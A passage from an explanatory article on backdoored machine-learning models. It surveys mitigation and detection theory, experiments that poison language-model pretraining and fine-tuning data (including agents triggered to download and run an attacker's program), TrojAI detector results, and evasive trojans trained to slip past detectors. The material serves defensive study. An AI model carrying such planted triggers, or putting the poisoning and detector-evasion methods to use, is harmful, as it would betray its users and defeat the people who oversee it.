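A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum has a size of at least some threshold τ, which is ½ here. If the vote depends on 3 inputs out of 1,000, only four of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parities have nonzero weight, and the difficulty is finding them.

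The bank can use Snoogle's model to find the right parities. The average squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If the model's average squared error is below τ²/16, no weight can be off by more than τ/4. In Snoogle's model, the four important weights are then at least 0.375 in size, and all the others are at most 0.125. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large weights by querying the model. The bank discards Snoogle's values for them and estimates new ones from its own data. Snoogle can't influence the resulting model, because any model accurate enough to pass leads to the same four parities.

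This global mitigation can take far less computation than learning. It works for decision trees of depth at most log₂ n and for functions that depend on at most log₂ n of the n inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their mitigator, which runs in polynomial time, with a learning algorithm that takes about n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 1,024. However, the supplied model can be wrong on at most about one input in n², ignoring constants, which is one in a million for the same n. Snoogle's loan classifier, at 90 percent accuracy, would make far too many errors to qualify.

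Their other results provide local mitigation, which corrects one answer at a time. They apply when the correct answers are close to a linear function of real numbers and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The bank draws two points on a line through the input x*, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from the answers to x*. For example, if the values at distances 4 and 5 from x* in the same direction are 18 and 20, extrapolation gives 10 at x*. The bank repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few wildly wrong answers have little effect on the result.

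Each chosen point must look like an ordinary random input, but in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only one point in 2¹⁰⁰ lies within half the radius of the center. A point drawn uniformly at random from a line through the center would land in that small central region half the time, and an attacker could have corrupted the region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive a sampling rule that gives each point the right distribution.

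The resulting points tend to be far from x*, which magnifies small errors. In the example, if the model returned 17.9 and 20.1, the bank would get 9.1 instead of 10, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.9. With n inputs, the guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 numbers, and the bank wants every estimate to be within $1,000 of the canonical one. The model must then be within 50 cents of the true price for most houses, and true prices must usually be within 50 cents of a linear formula, but few real tasks fit a linear formula that closely.

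Snoogle can also choose where the estimate falls within the $1,000 margin. An improved version prevents Snoogle from pushing estimates systematically up or down, if the noise in the true prices is random rather than maliciously chosen. With n inputs, the errors then grow in proportion to n^0.9 instead of n. For 100 inputs, that is 63 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

If the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree d, the bank needs d + 1 points on the line instead of two. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labeled data, whereas learning the polynomial from scratch takes at least on the order of n^(cd) examples for some constant c. But errors can now grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for a quadratic with 100 inputs, again ignoring constants. Alam and Saalmann describe an older version, for polynomials in modular arithmetic, that avoids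 this growth in errors. If the model is wrong on at most one input in 3(d + 1), all d + 1 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, and when they are, they determine the answer at x* exactly.

All of these methods need a rule that connects the answer on one input to the answers on random other inputs. Addition and polynomials have such rules, but nobody knows one for recognizing a face or judging whether a loan application is honest. If the correct answers for different customers are unrelated, a bank can't use some of them to repair a corrupted one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that secure mitigation is impossible without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

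Even where the structure exists, the bank may not need Snoogle, because a bank that knew house prices were nearly linear in 100 numbers could fit its own formula with data from a few hundred sales. The linear mitigator removes the need for that data, which matters only if labeled data are very expensive. The case for mitigation is stronger for the Fourier-heavy functions, which appear to be infeasible to learn from random examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

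### Is disarming easier than detecting?

A bank that can compute a trustworthy answer can compare it with the model's answer, and if they differ, it learns that something is wrong with this input. It still won't know whether Snoogle planted the error, because honest models also make mistakes. Removal without detection therefore means that the bank doesn't have to decide whether the model has a backdoor, though it can still discover bad inputs.

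*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) examines when this comparison works. It studies a different threat, in which the trainer is honest and an attacker looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. Defense by detection requires the defender to flag every such input, while defense by mitigation also lets the defender return its own correct answer instead. In both cases, the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

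Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, where each input has one correct answer, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. The defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by returning the model's answer whenever the detector doesn't flag the input, and can turn a mitigator into a detector by flagging every input on which the mitigator and the model disagree. They note that it's unclear whether the equivalence holds when the trainer is malicious, so the result doesn't settle the question for planted backdoors.

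The comparison does not work for generative tasks, such as writing text, because many different outputs can be correct. Two good models will usually write different replies to the same prompt, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag almost every reply.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Each question has a difficulty level. A correct answer to a level-k question is another question, at level k + √k or higher, and the number of training examples needed to answer questions up to level k is roughly proportional to k. Cryptography enforces the levels. Each training example contains a new digital signature, and a level-k question includes a proof that whoever made it had k different signatures.

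Suppose an honest company trains a model that can answer questions up to level one million. An attacker starts with an easy question and keeps feeding the model its own answers. After about 2,000 steps, the attacker has a question slightly above level one million, which the model can't answer, and encrypts it. Half of all ordinary questions are also encrypted, in a way that lets the model work on them without decrypting them. A detector can't tell the attacker's question from an ordinary one, even with far more examples than the company used to train the model.

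Mitigation works because the attacker can't get much beyond the model's own level. The hardest question the attacker can extract is at about level 1,001,000. If the defender collects roughly another thousand examples that the attacker hasn't seen, the defender can answer that question too, without knowing whether an attacker sent it.

The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including a special form of encryption that lets the attacker check that the model fails on the encrypted question. Gluch and Goldwasser designed the task to separate mitigation from detection, and it is very different from ordinary text generation. Still, the result shows that a defense against bad inputs to a generative model doesn't have to include a way to recognize them.

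## Can training data alone install a behavior that cannot be recovered?

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control than Snoogle, which delivered the whole model. Planting a simple backdoor this way still takes little effort. Recovering the backdoor's rule seems feasible if the model learned the rule only from the labels on the examples and the defender can get enough triggers to learn from.

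### A few hundred documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase.

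Training on 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 documents were too few for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect in small models. A defender therefore can't rely on clean data to cancel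 the effect of poisoned data.

However, writing gibberish is an easy behavior to learn. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting poisoned pages into the training data, not the number of pages needed, because someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

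*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it would be for an attacker to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. In a simulation on archived pages, about 3.4 percent of the pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of the pages where they survived then passed the filters that developers use to remove unsuitable text. Multiplying the three gives 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Automated commenting could reach that many pages. But the comments averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

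### Surviving later training

A backdoor from pretraining also has to survive the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to train each one as an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behavior was to download and run an attacker's program whenever a certain word appeared in a file path.

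The largest model, with 4 billion weights, gave the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts containing the trigger. The figure was 51.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent for one with 0.6 billion. These models were trained on about half a million poisoned documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger that was less effective to begin with, the rate was 1.4 percent. A few hundred poisoned documents can make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can make an agent attack its user.

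Graf and colleagues found that model size had the opposite effect. They planted a general bias, with no trigger, toward one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, about 40 percent of the bias remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15 percent remained in one with 709 million. The two teams measured such different behaviors that their results may not conflict.

Whether clean training removes a backdoor may also depend on the behavior it triggers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the resulting backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, then deactivated it. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor of Hu and colleagues. Both teams used preference data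 about harmless answers, which directly opposes the first backdoor's behavior, complying with harmful requests, but has little to do with the second's, running commands.

### Installing a rule means learning it

After a successful attack, the defender wants to recover the rule V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko proves that if V affected training only through labels, the defender can also learn it from labels.

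The attacker draws inputs x₁, …, xₘ from some distribution D and labels each one with V(xᵢ). The training procedure uses this labeled sample, S, to determine where to teach the hidden behavior. The rest of the procedure, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V and may run the training, but the backdoor has to work on new inputs from the same D.

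Let B be a quick check of whether a model shows the hidden behavior on a given input, and define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h(x), we train a model on S, run it on x and check whether the hidden behavior appears. This procedure is a learning algorithm, because it takes labeled examples and predicts whether a new input is a trigger. If the backdoor fails on 10 percent of triggers and activates on 2 percent of other inputs, h makes mistakes at the same rates.

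If an attacker installs a rule through training data alone, a defender with as many labeled examples can rerun the training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from labeled examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning the rule.

Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the lemma still applies.

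The lemma keeps the two error rates separate, which matters when triggers are rare. If one input in a million is a trigger, a program that always answers "no" is almost never wrong, even though it misses every trigger. Kaneko's formal definition of an unrecoverable rule uses only the overall error rate, so for rare triggers the lemma is more informative than the impossibility theorem that follows from it.

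An efficient procedure can still be far too expensive to repeat. Rerunning the attacker's could mean pretraining a large model again.

The proof is only a few lines long and easy to check. Kaneko's experiments deserve more caution because they come from a single-author preprint from October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply yet.

### A secret position and a dense key

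Kaneko ran the experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of labeled examples, to classify whether an input was a trigger. This fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining. It also differs slightly from the procedure in the proof, where the defender copies the attacker's procedure exactly.

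In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker's key was another such list. The rule multiplied the two lists entry by entry, added up the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In a smaller example that divides by 10 and has a threshold of 5, the key (3, 7, 4) and the input (2, 5, 9) give 6 + 35 + 36 = 77. The remainder is 7, so the input is a trigger.

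Kaneko compared two kinds of key. A sparse key has a 1 in one secret position and zeros elsewhere, so the rule depends only on whether the number in that position is at least 512. A dense key consists of 16 random numbers. Learning its rule from examples is a problem related to Learning With Errors, with rounding in place of random errors.

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the accuracies on new inputs were as follows (guessing scores 0.5):

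| Model | Attacker, sparse key | Defender, sparse key | Attacker, dense key | Defender, dense key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the sparse key, the attacker and the defender both improved with more triggers. On Qwen2.5-7B, going from 100 triggers to 1,000 raised the attacker's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.79 and the defender's from 0.57 to 0.76. With the dense key, neither improved. The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples, scoring between 0.82 and 0.87 on them, but this didn't help with new inputs.

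Gradient descent fails on the dense key because it needs partial progress to improve the network's predictions. With the sparse key, a network that relies slightly more on the right position does slightly better than chance, so the gradient points toward the rule. But a guess at a dense key that gets 15 of the 16 numbers right and the last one wrong will almost always do no better than chance.

There are 1,024¹⁶, or 2¹⁶⁰, possible keys, and the rules for almost any two keys agree on half of all inputs. A given change to the network can therefore bring it noticeably closer to only a tiny fraction of these rules. For a typical key, the part of the gradient that depends on the key is smaller than one part in 10²⁰, while chance variation among 10,000 examples is about one part in 100. The network lowers its error by memorizing the examples instead of learning the rule.

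Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment tests the limits of gradient descent, not how hard lattice problems are. The defender's failure on the dense key is also unsurprising because the attacker never managed to install a working rule.

### More realistic triggers

The next experiment used rules closer to those in the backdoor literature. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5 percent. For every k, the typical numbers were either the same or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. Each step is roughly a factor of three, so the two sides' needs were similar but not necessarily equal.

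Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose designers had aimed to evade particular detectors:

| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern of words (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

A defender with enough labeled examples could recover all three rules about as well as the attacker had installed them, so evading a detector evidently doesn't make a rule hard to learn.

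The hidden behavior in these experiments was easy to recognize, so a defender who has the suspect model and knows which sentence to look for could identify triggers by running the model, without learning the rule. Learning the rule is more useful when the output looks ordinary, as a loan approval does, and investigators already know which past approvals were corrupt.

As with the signature backdoor, a defender who recovers the rule may still be unable to make triggers. In the signature scheme Ethereum uses for transactions, anyone can compute the signer's public key from a few signed messages. Someone could write a training program that computes the key from the labeled triggers and builds the signature check into a model. The rule would then enter only through labels, as Kaneko's definition requires. A defender could recover the check in the same way, but only the attacker could sign new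 triggers. Gradient descent would not discover such a check by itself, so this is a gap in what the theorem covers and not a practical poisoning attack.

### Other ways in

Kaneko classifies backdoors by how information about the rule reaches the model. The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues and the blind spot of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa both depend on tampered random numbers, so the lemma covers neither.

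| How the rule reaches the model | Example | Does the lemma apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on training examples | The three published attacks above | Yes |
| Preference data computed from such labels | Poisoned choices between two answers | Yes |
| A secret in the prompt | A key in the deployed instructions | No, but the defender can read the secret |
| Training inputs optimized for a secret | Text crafted to teach a response it doesn't contain | No |
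| Random numbers used in training | Random Fourier features | No |
| Weights or added components | The signature backdoor and cryptographic transformer circuits | No |
| Direct choice of the function | The obfuscated circuit in the run-time detection game | No |
| An outside service | A remote program that checks signatures | No |

An attacker who controls only the data can still use the optimized inputs. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues crafted training text that makes a language model give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appear in the text. They did this to help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data, but a filter that searched the data for the trigger would find nothing. The lemma doesn't apply because the crafted text contains information about the secret and doesn't resemble the inputs that later activate the behavior.

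Poisoned documents can also install a hidden behavior by describing it in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the behavior in sample conversations with documents that stated the rule, as though describing how a system works. For the file-path trigger and the largest model, the success rate was 3.2 percent with the demonstrations and 92.7 percent with the statements.

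A document could also state a dense key, so that gradient descent would not have to infer it from labels. This might avoid the limit in Kaneko's result, though Hu and colleagues' rule was simple enough to learn from labels. Nobody has shown that a model can learn a long key from documents and apply it correctly to new inputs. Even if one could, a defender might get the key by questioning the model. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness in any of these ways.

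### Where would the labeled triggers come from?

The theorem assumes the defender has labeled triggers, and a defender who has those already knows that the model has a backdoor. It therefore doesn't help a bank that only suspects Snoogle of planting one. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggers by attacking their own models or by investigating incidents.

The examples also have to be representative. If a rule responds to any of ten unrelated phrases and every known incident involved the same one, the defender will recover only a tenth of the rule. A secret whitelist is even harder to recover, because the names on it need not have anything in common. A tax authority that discovered half of the names would learn nothing about the other half. The theorem still holds, but only because it assumes the defender has as many examples as the attacker used, which would include nearly every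 name.

Kaneko tried to get labels without the attacker's help by using Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion tool, to search the backdoored model for strings that seemed to set off the hostile sentence. The defender then put these strings into new inputs, ran the model and labeled each input by whether the sentence appeared. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 5 percent error even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know the hostile sentence in advance.

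Even simple triggers can be hard to find. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues searched for planted triggers when they had full access to the weights and knew the attacker's goal. Their best method recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. A standard search that uses gradients to improve a prompt step by step never recovered it, because it kept finding other prompts that made the model misbehave.

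## How often do detectors find planted triggers in practice?

In blind tests on networks with at most 9 billion weights, the best detectors usually rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. Those tests were too small to show whether false alarms are rare enough for screening a large public collection of models. Detectors are less reliable at recovering the planted trigger than at flagging a backdoored model.

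Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's methods and results. The scores date from 2020 to 2024, and the program did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or the largest language models.

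### What each method assumes

The best-known early detector is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 trigger inversion method for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest pixel change that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. Getting a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally takes changes across much of the picture. If someone has trained the model to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears, a change the size of the square is enough. Neural Cleanse flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

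Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small and looking the same on every image. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out, it can miss a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp. A later method, FeatureRE, looks for triggers in the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels, and another, UNICORN, searches both.

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, search the training data for poisoned examples. They run all the examples with a given label through the network and record the activations in one of its later layers. If some stop signs with yellow squares are labeled "speed limit", the network learns to use the square to assign that label. The activations for these signs therefore tend to differ from those for real speed limit signs. The spectral method finds the direction in which the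 activations vary most and discards the examples farthest along it. The clustering method divides the activations into two groups and checks whether one looks poisoned. Both methods need the poisoned data, which a bank that bought a finished model from Snoogle wouldn't have. TrojAI largely left such methods out for this reason.

A defender can also train a classifier to recognize backdoored models from their weights, but someone must first train many clean and backdoored networks to serve as examples. Some backdoors are visible in the weights. If a trigger sends every input to one class, the network's last layer must map a much wider range of internal features to that class than to the others. A TrojAI team from the University of California San Diego found that this typically leaves an unusual accumulation of positive weights in that class's row. Once trained, the classifier can check a new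 model almost instantly, whereas trigger inversion requires a long search for each one. However, the classifier has only learned what backdoors look like in the architectures and attacks it was trained on.

### The TrojAI tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models for TrojAI and put backdoors, which the program calls trojans, in about half of them. The models' tasks ranged from recognizing images to spotting malware and writing text. In each round, NIST published some labeled models for the teams to learn from and kept the others secret. The teams submitted detectors as software, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. No one could examine the secret models by hand or adjust a detector during a run.

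The program eventually adopted AUC (area under the curve) as its main measure. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the best trigger inversion results in several rounds with those of a simple linear classifier that uses only the models' weights.

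| Task and round | Secret test models | Trigger inversion | Linear weight classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | Not reported |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | Not reported |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
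| Network traffic analysis, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | Not reported |

Neither method was always better. The linear classifier was nearly perfect on one set of image models and no better than chance on a set of object detectors five months later. The trigger inversion scores somewhat overstate that method's performance, because the teams reported them for only 17 of about two dozen rounds, and the method had mostly worked acceptably in those 17.

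Detectors that scored well in one round often didn't do so in the next. When NIST tested detectors from three successive image rounds on models from the other rounds, many did poorly, although one team's later detectors did better. In the third round, that team's first few promising entries had scored very well on the public models but badly on the secret ones. Combining detectors from different teams outperformed the best single detector in nearly every round tested, which suggests that the detectors made different mistakes.

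The perfect score for language models needs the most caution. One of the detectors that achieved it was BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, which searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model trained to write a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even if the trigger is absent. BAIT tries different first words and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. In the team's own tests, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and an output together. This approach depends on the hidden behavior being a fixed piece of text, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, has no fixed output.

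BAIT and the other top detectors are unlikely to have succeeded by luck. If six of the 12 secret models were clean, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly. But a detector that raises no false alarms on six clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

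### Having a clean relative

Detection is much easier if the defender has a clean model closely related to the suspect one. When NIST made its backdoored models by fine-tuning a public model, the teams could subtract the original weights and examine what had changed. NIST therefore trained models from random weights when it could, but that was too expensive for language models.

Random starting weights create a problem for classifiers that compare models weight by weight. The units within a layer can come in any order, so two networks that compute the same function can have their weights in different places. The linear classifier's developers tested it on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, an academic contest whose organizers trained every network from random weights. The classifier's AUC was 0.54 for simple networks that read handwritten digits and 0.44 for vision transformers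 that recognize traffic signs.

The developers then sorted the numbers in each block of weights by size before comparing models. This discards each weight's position, but it also stops the order of the units from affecting the comparison. The AUC rose to 0.87 for the digit networks and 0.90 for the transformers. Sorting made detection worse when the models started from the same model and the positions were informative. For one group of fine-tuned image classifiers, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. These figures come from the developers' own split of the public models, not from the contest.

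A 2024 contest on language models also showed the value of having related models to compare. Researchers at ETH Zurich had poisoned the human preference data used to train several copies of Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model. Adding a secret string to the end of a request made a copy give harmful answers it would otherwise have refused. Each copy had a different string, and contestants had to find them. Several leading contestants compared the copies' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and concentrated on tokens whose embeddings differed most between copies. This works well with several sister models, but a bank with one model from Snoogle would have nothing to compare it with unless Snoogle had started from a public model.

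### When one model in a thousand is backdoored

In TrojAI, about half of the models had backdoors. Nobody knows the proportion among the models that people download, but it is presumably far smaller, which would make any given alarm more likely to be false.

Suppose that one model in a thousand is backdoored. A detector flags 95 percent of backdoored models and 5 percent of clean ones. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to an AUC of 0.99, which is better than most of the TrojAI results. Running the detector on 100,000 models would give the following results:

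| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 flagged models, only 95 (about 1.9 percent) have a backdoor. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. But that chance was already small, and the calculation assumes that the attacker didn't choose the backdoor to evade this detector.

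An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 95/5 = 19 here. The odds rise from 1:999 to 19:999, or a 1.9 percent chance. If the bank already has reason to distrust Snoogle and puts the odds at 1:9, the same alarm raises them to 19:9, or a 68 percent chance. In the original example, a second alarm from an equally good, independent detector would raise the chance from 1.9 percent to 27 percent. In practice, two detectors may well respond to the same harmless oddity, in which case the second alarm adds little.

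A flagged model would be more likely backdoored than clean only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.1 percent. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 could reach that rate by flagging only the most suspicious models, but under the same bell-curve assumption, it would then catch only about one backdoored model in six.

No TrojAI round was large enough to verify such a low rate. The largest secret test set had 504 models, about 250 of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on 250 clean models could still have a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. In the example, that rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms for every 95 correct detections. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a test would need about 3,000 clean models and no false alarms.

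### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, and many of them came from shortcuts that the networks had learned without anyone planting them. For example, a network trained on photographs in which cows usually stand on grass may learn to use grass as a sign of a cow. Anyone who discovers this can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans.

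They also describe a way to search a clean image classifier for natural trojans, which nobody planted, by comparing its accuracy under different conditions. For pictures of military facilities, accuracy between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from accuracy during the rest of the day by about 14 standard errors. That is far too large to be chance, even after a search through many possible time windows.

NIST made its TrojAI test models as accurate as it could and trained them to resist adversarial examples, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. Most developers don't prepare their models to make backdoor detection easier, so false alarms may be more common on ordinary models than they were in TrojAI.

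*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argued that detecting planted triggers is difficult in principle. Suppose that many of the cat pictures in a data set, and no other pictures, include a small yellow sticker. An attacker may have added the stickers to train the network to answer "cat" whenever one appears. Or the pictures may come from an animal shelter that puts yellow stickers on its cages. The data and the trained network could be identical in both cases. No method that uses only the data or the network could then be right in both, because the cases differ only in where the stickers came from.

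A detector must therefore assume something about how backdoors differ from natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and built a detector with a guarantee that holds when this is true. The assumption is reasonable if the attacker wants the trigger to override everything else in the image, but it fails if the attacker uses a weaker trigger or the data contain a stronger natural feature.

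In 2024, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues treated detection as a hypothesis test and proved that no detector can work without assumptions about the attacker, unless the set of possible inputs is very small. This is consistent with the high TrojAI scores, because the teams had examples of NIST's attacks to learn from.

One response is to ignore where a behavior came from. If a sticker changes the answer, a bank would want to know, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Reese and colleagues suggest that backdoor detectors could help find accidental flaws of this kind. But the bank would still need to know who put the flaw there to decide whether to sue Snoogle.

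### Recovering the trigger from a language model

If a detector produces the trigger, the bank can test it, which makes false alarms much easier to dismiss. With language models, however, Hughes and colleagues found that a string that sets off the behavior is often not the one the attacker planted.

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received a language model and a list of the outputs that its hidden triggers produced, and had to find the triggers. The best teams found strings that produced the listed outputs almost every time, but recovered only a small share of the planted triggers.

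*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that when researchers replaced the planted trigger words with others they chose, the backdoored model could still answer harmful requests. This makes it easier to discover that a model misbehaves, but finding such words doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since people regularly find strings that make clean models misbehave too.

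In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried to extract the original trigger from the model itself, because language models often memorize parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. Their scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model generate text, looks for recurring pieces, and tests each one as a possible trigger. It ranks the candidates by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behavior, or to train anything.

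*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant defensive result. The scanner was tested on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, a behavior that varies from one answer to the next. It rebuilt a working trigger for most of them. The scanner has no formal guarantee and is designed mainly for triggers that are fixed strings.

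A separate test shows that detection depends heavily on the kind of trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was any text that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the backdoored model write 512 short passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which doesn't express enough obsession to set off the behavior.

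Sampling more passages would take little compute, and at this rate 10,000 passages would contain about 20 related ones. But those passages might share a subject but no wording, so a scanner that looks for recurring strings could still miss the pattern. The researchers also ranked the 512 passages with their own measure of suspicion. The question about the book came second, between two meaningless passages of arithmetic and numbers, so a person would have had to recognize it as the interesting one. This test covered only one backdoor, of a kind that the Microsoft scanner was not mainly designed to find.

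### Attackers who have the detector

All of these scores are for backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the detector being tested. Many detectors are public, so a real attacker could check a model against them before releasing it.

The simplest way for Snoogle to exploit the detector would be to train one backdoored model after another, with different random starting weights, and deliver the first that passes. If each model independently has a 5 percent chance of being missed, Snoogle would have about an even chance of success within 14 attempts. The detector's 95 percent catch rate would not protect the bank, because Snoogle would deliver only models that the detector had missed.

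An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by making evasion part of the training. Mazeika and colleagues created what they call evasive trojans by training networks to resemble clean ones, as well as to be accurate and respond to the trigger. A range of detectors became much less effective. Detectors measure some difference between clean and backdoored models, and training can reduce that difference like any other error, as long as the trigger still works without it.

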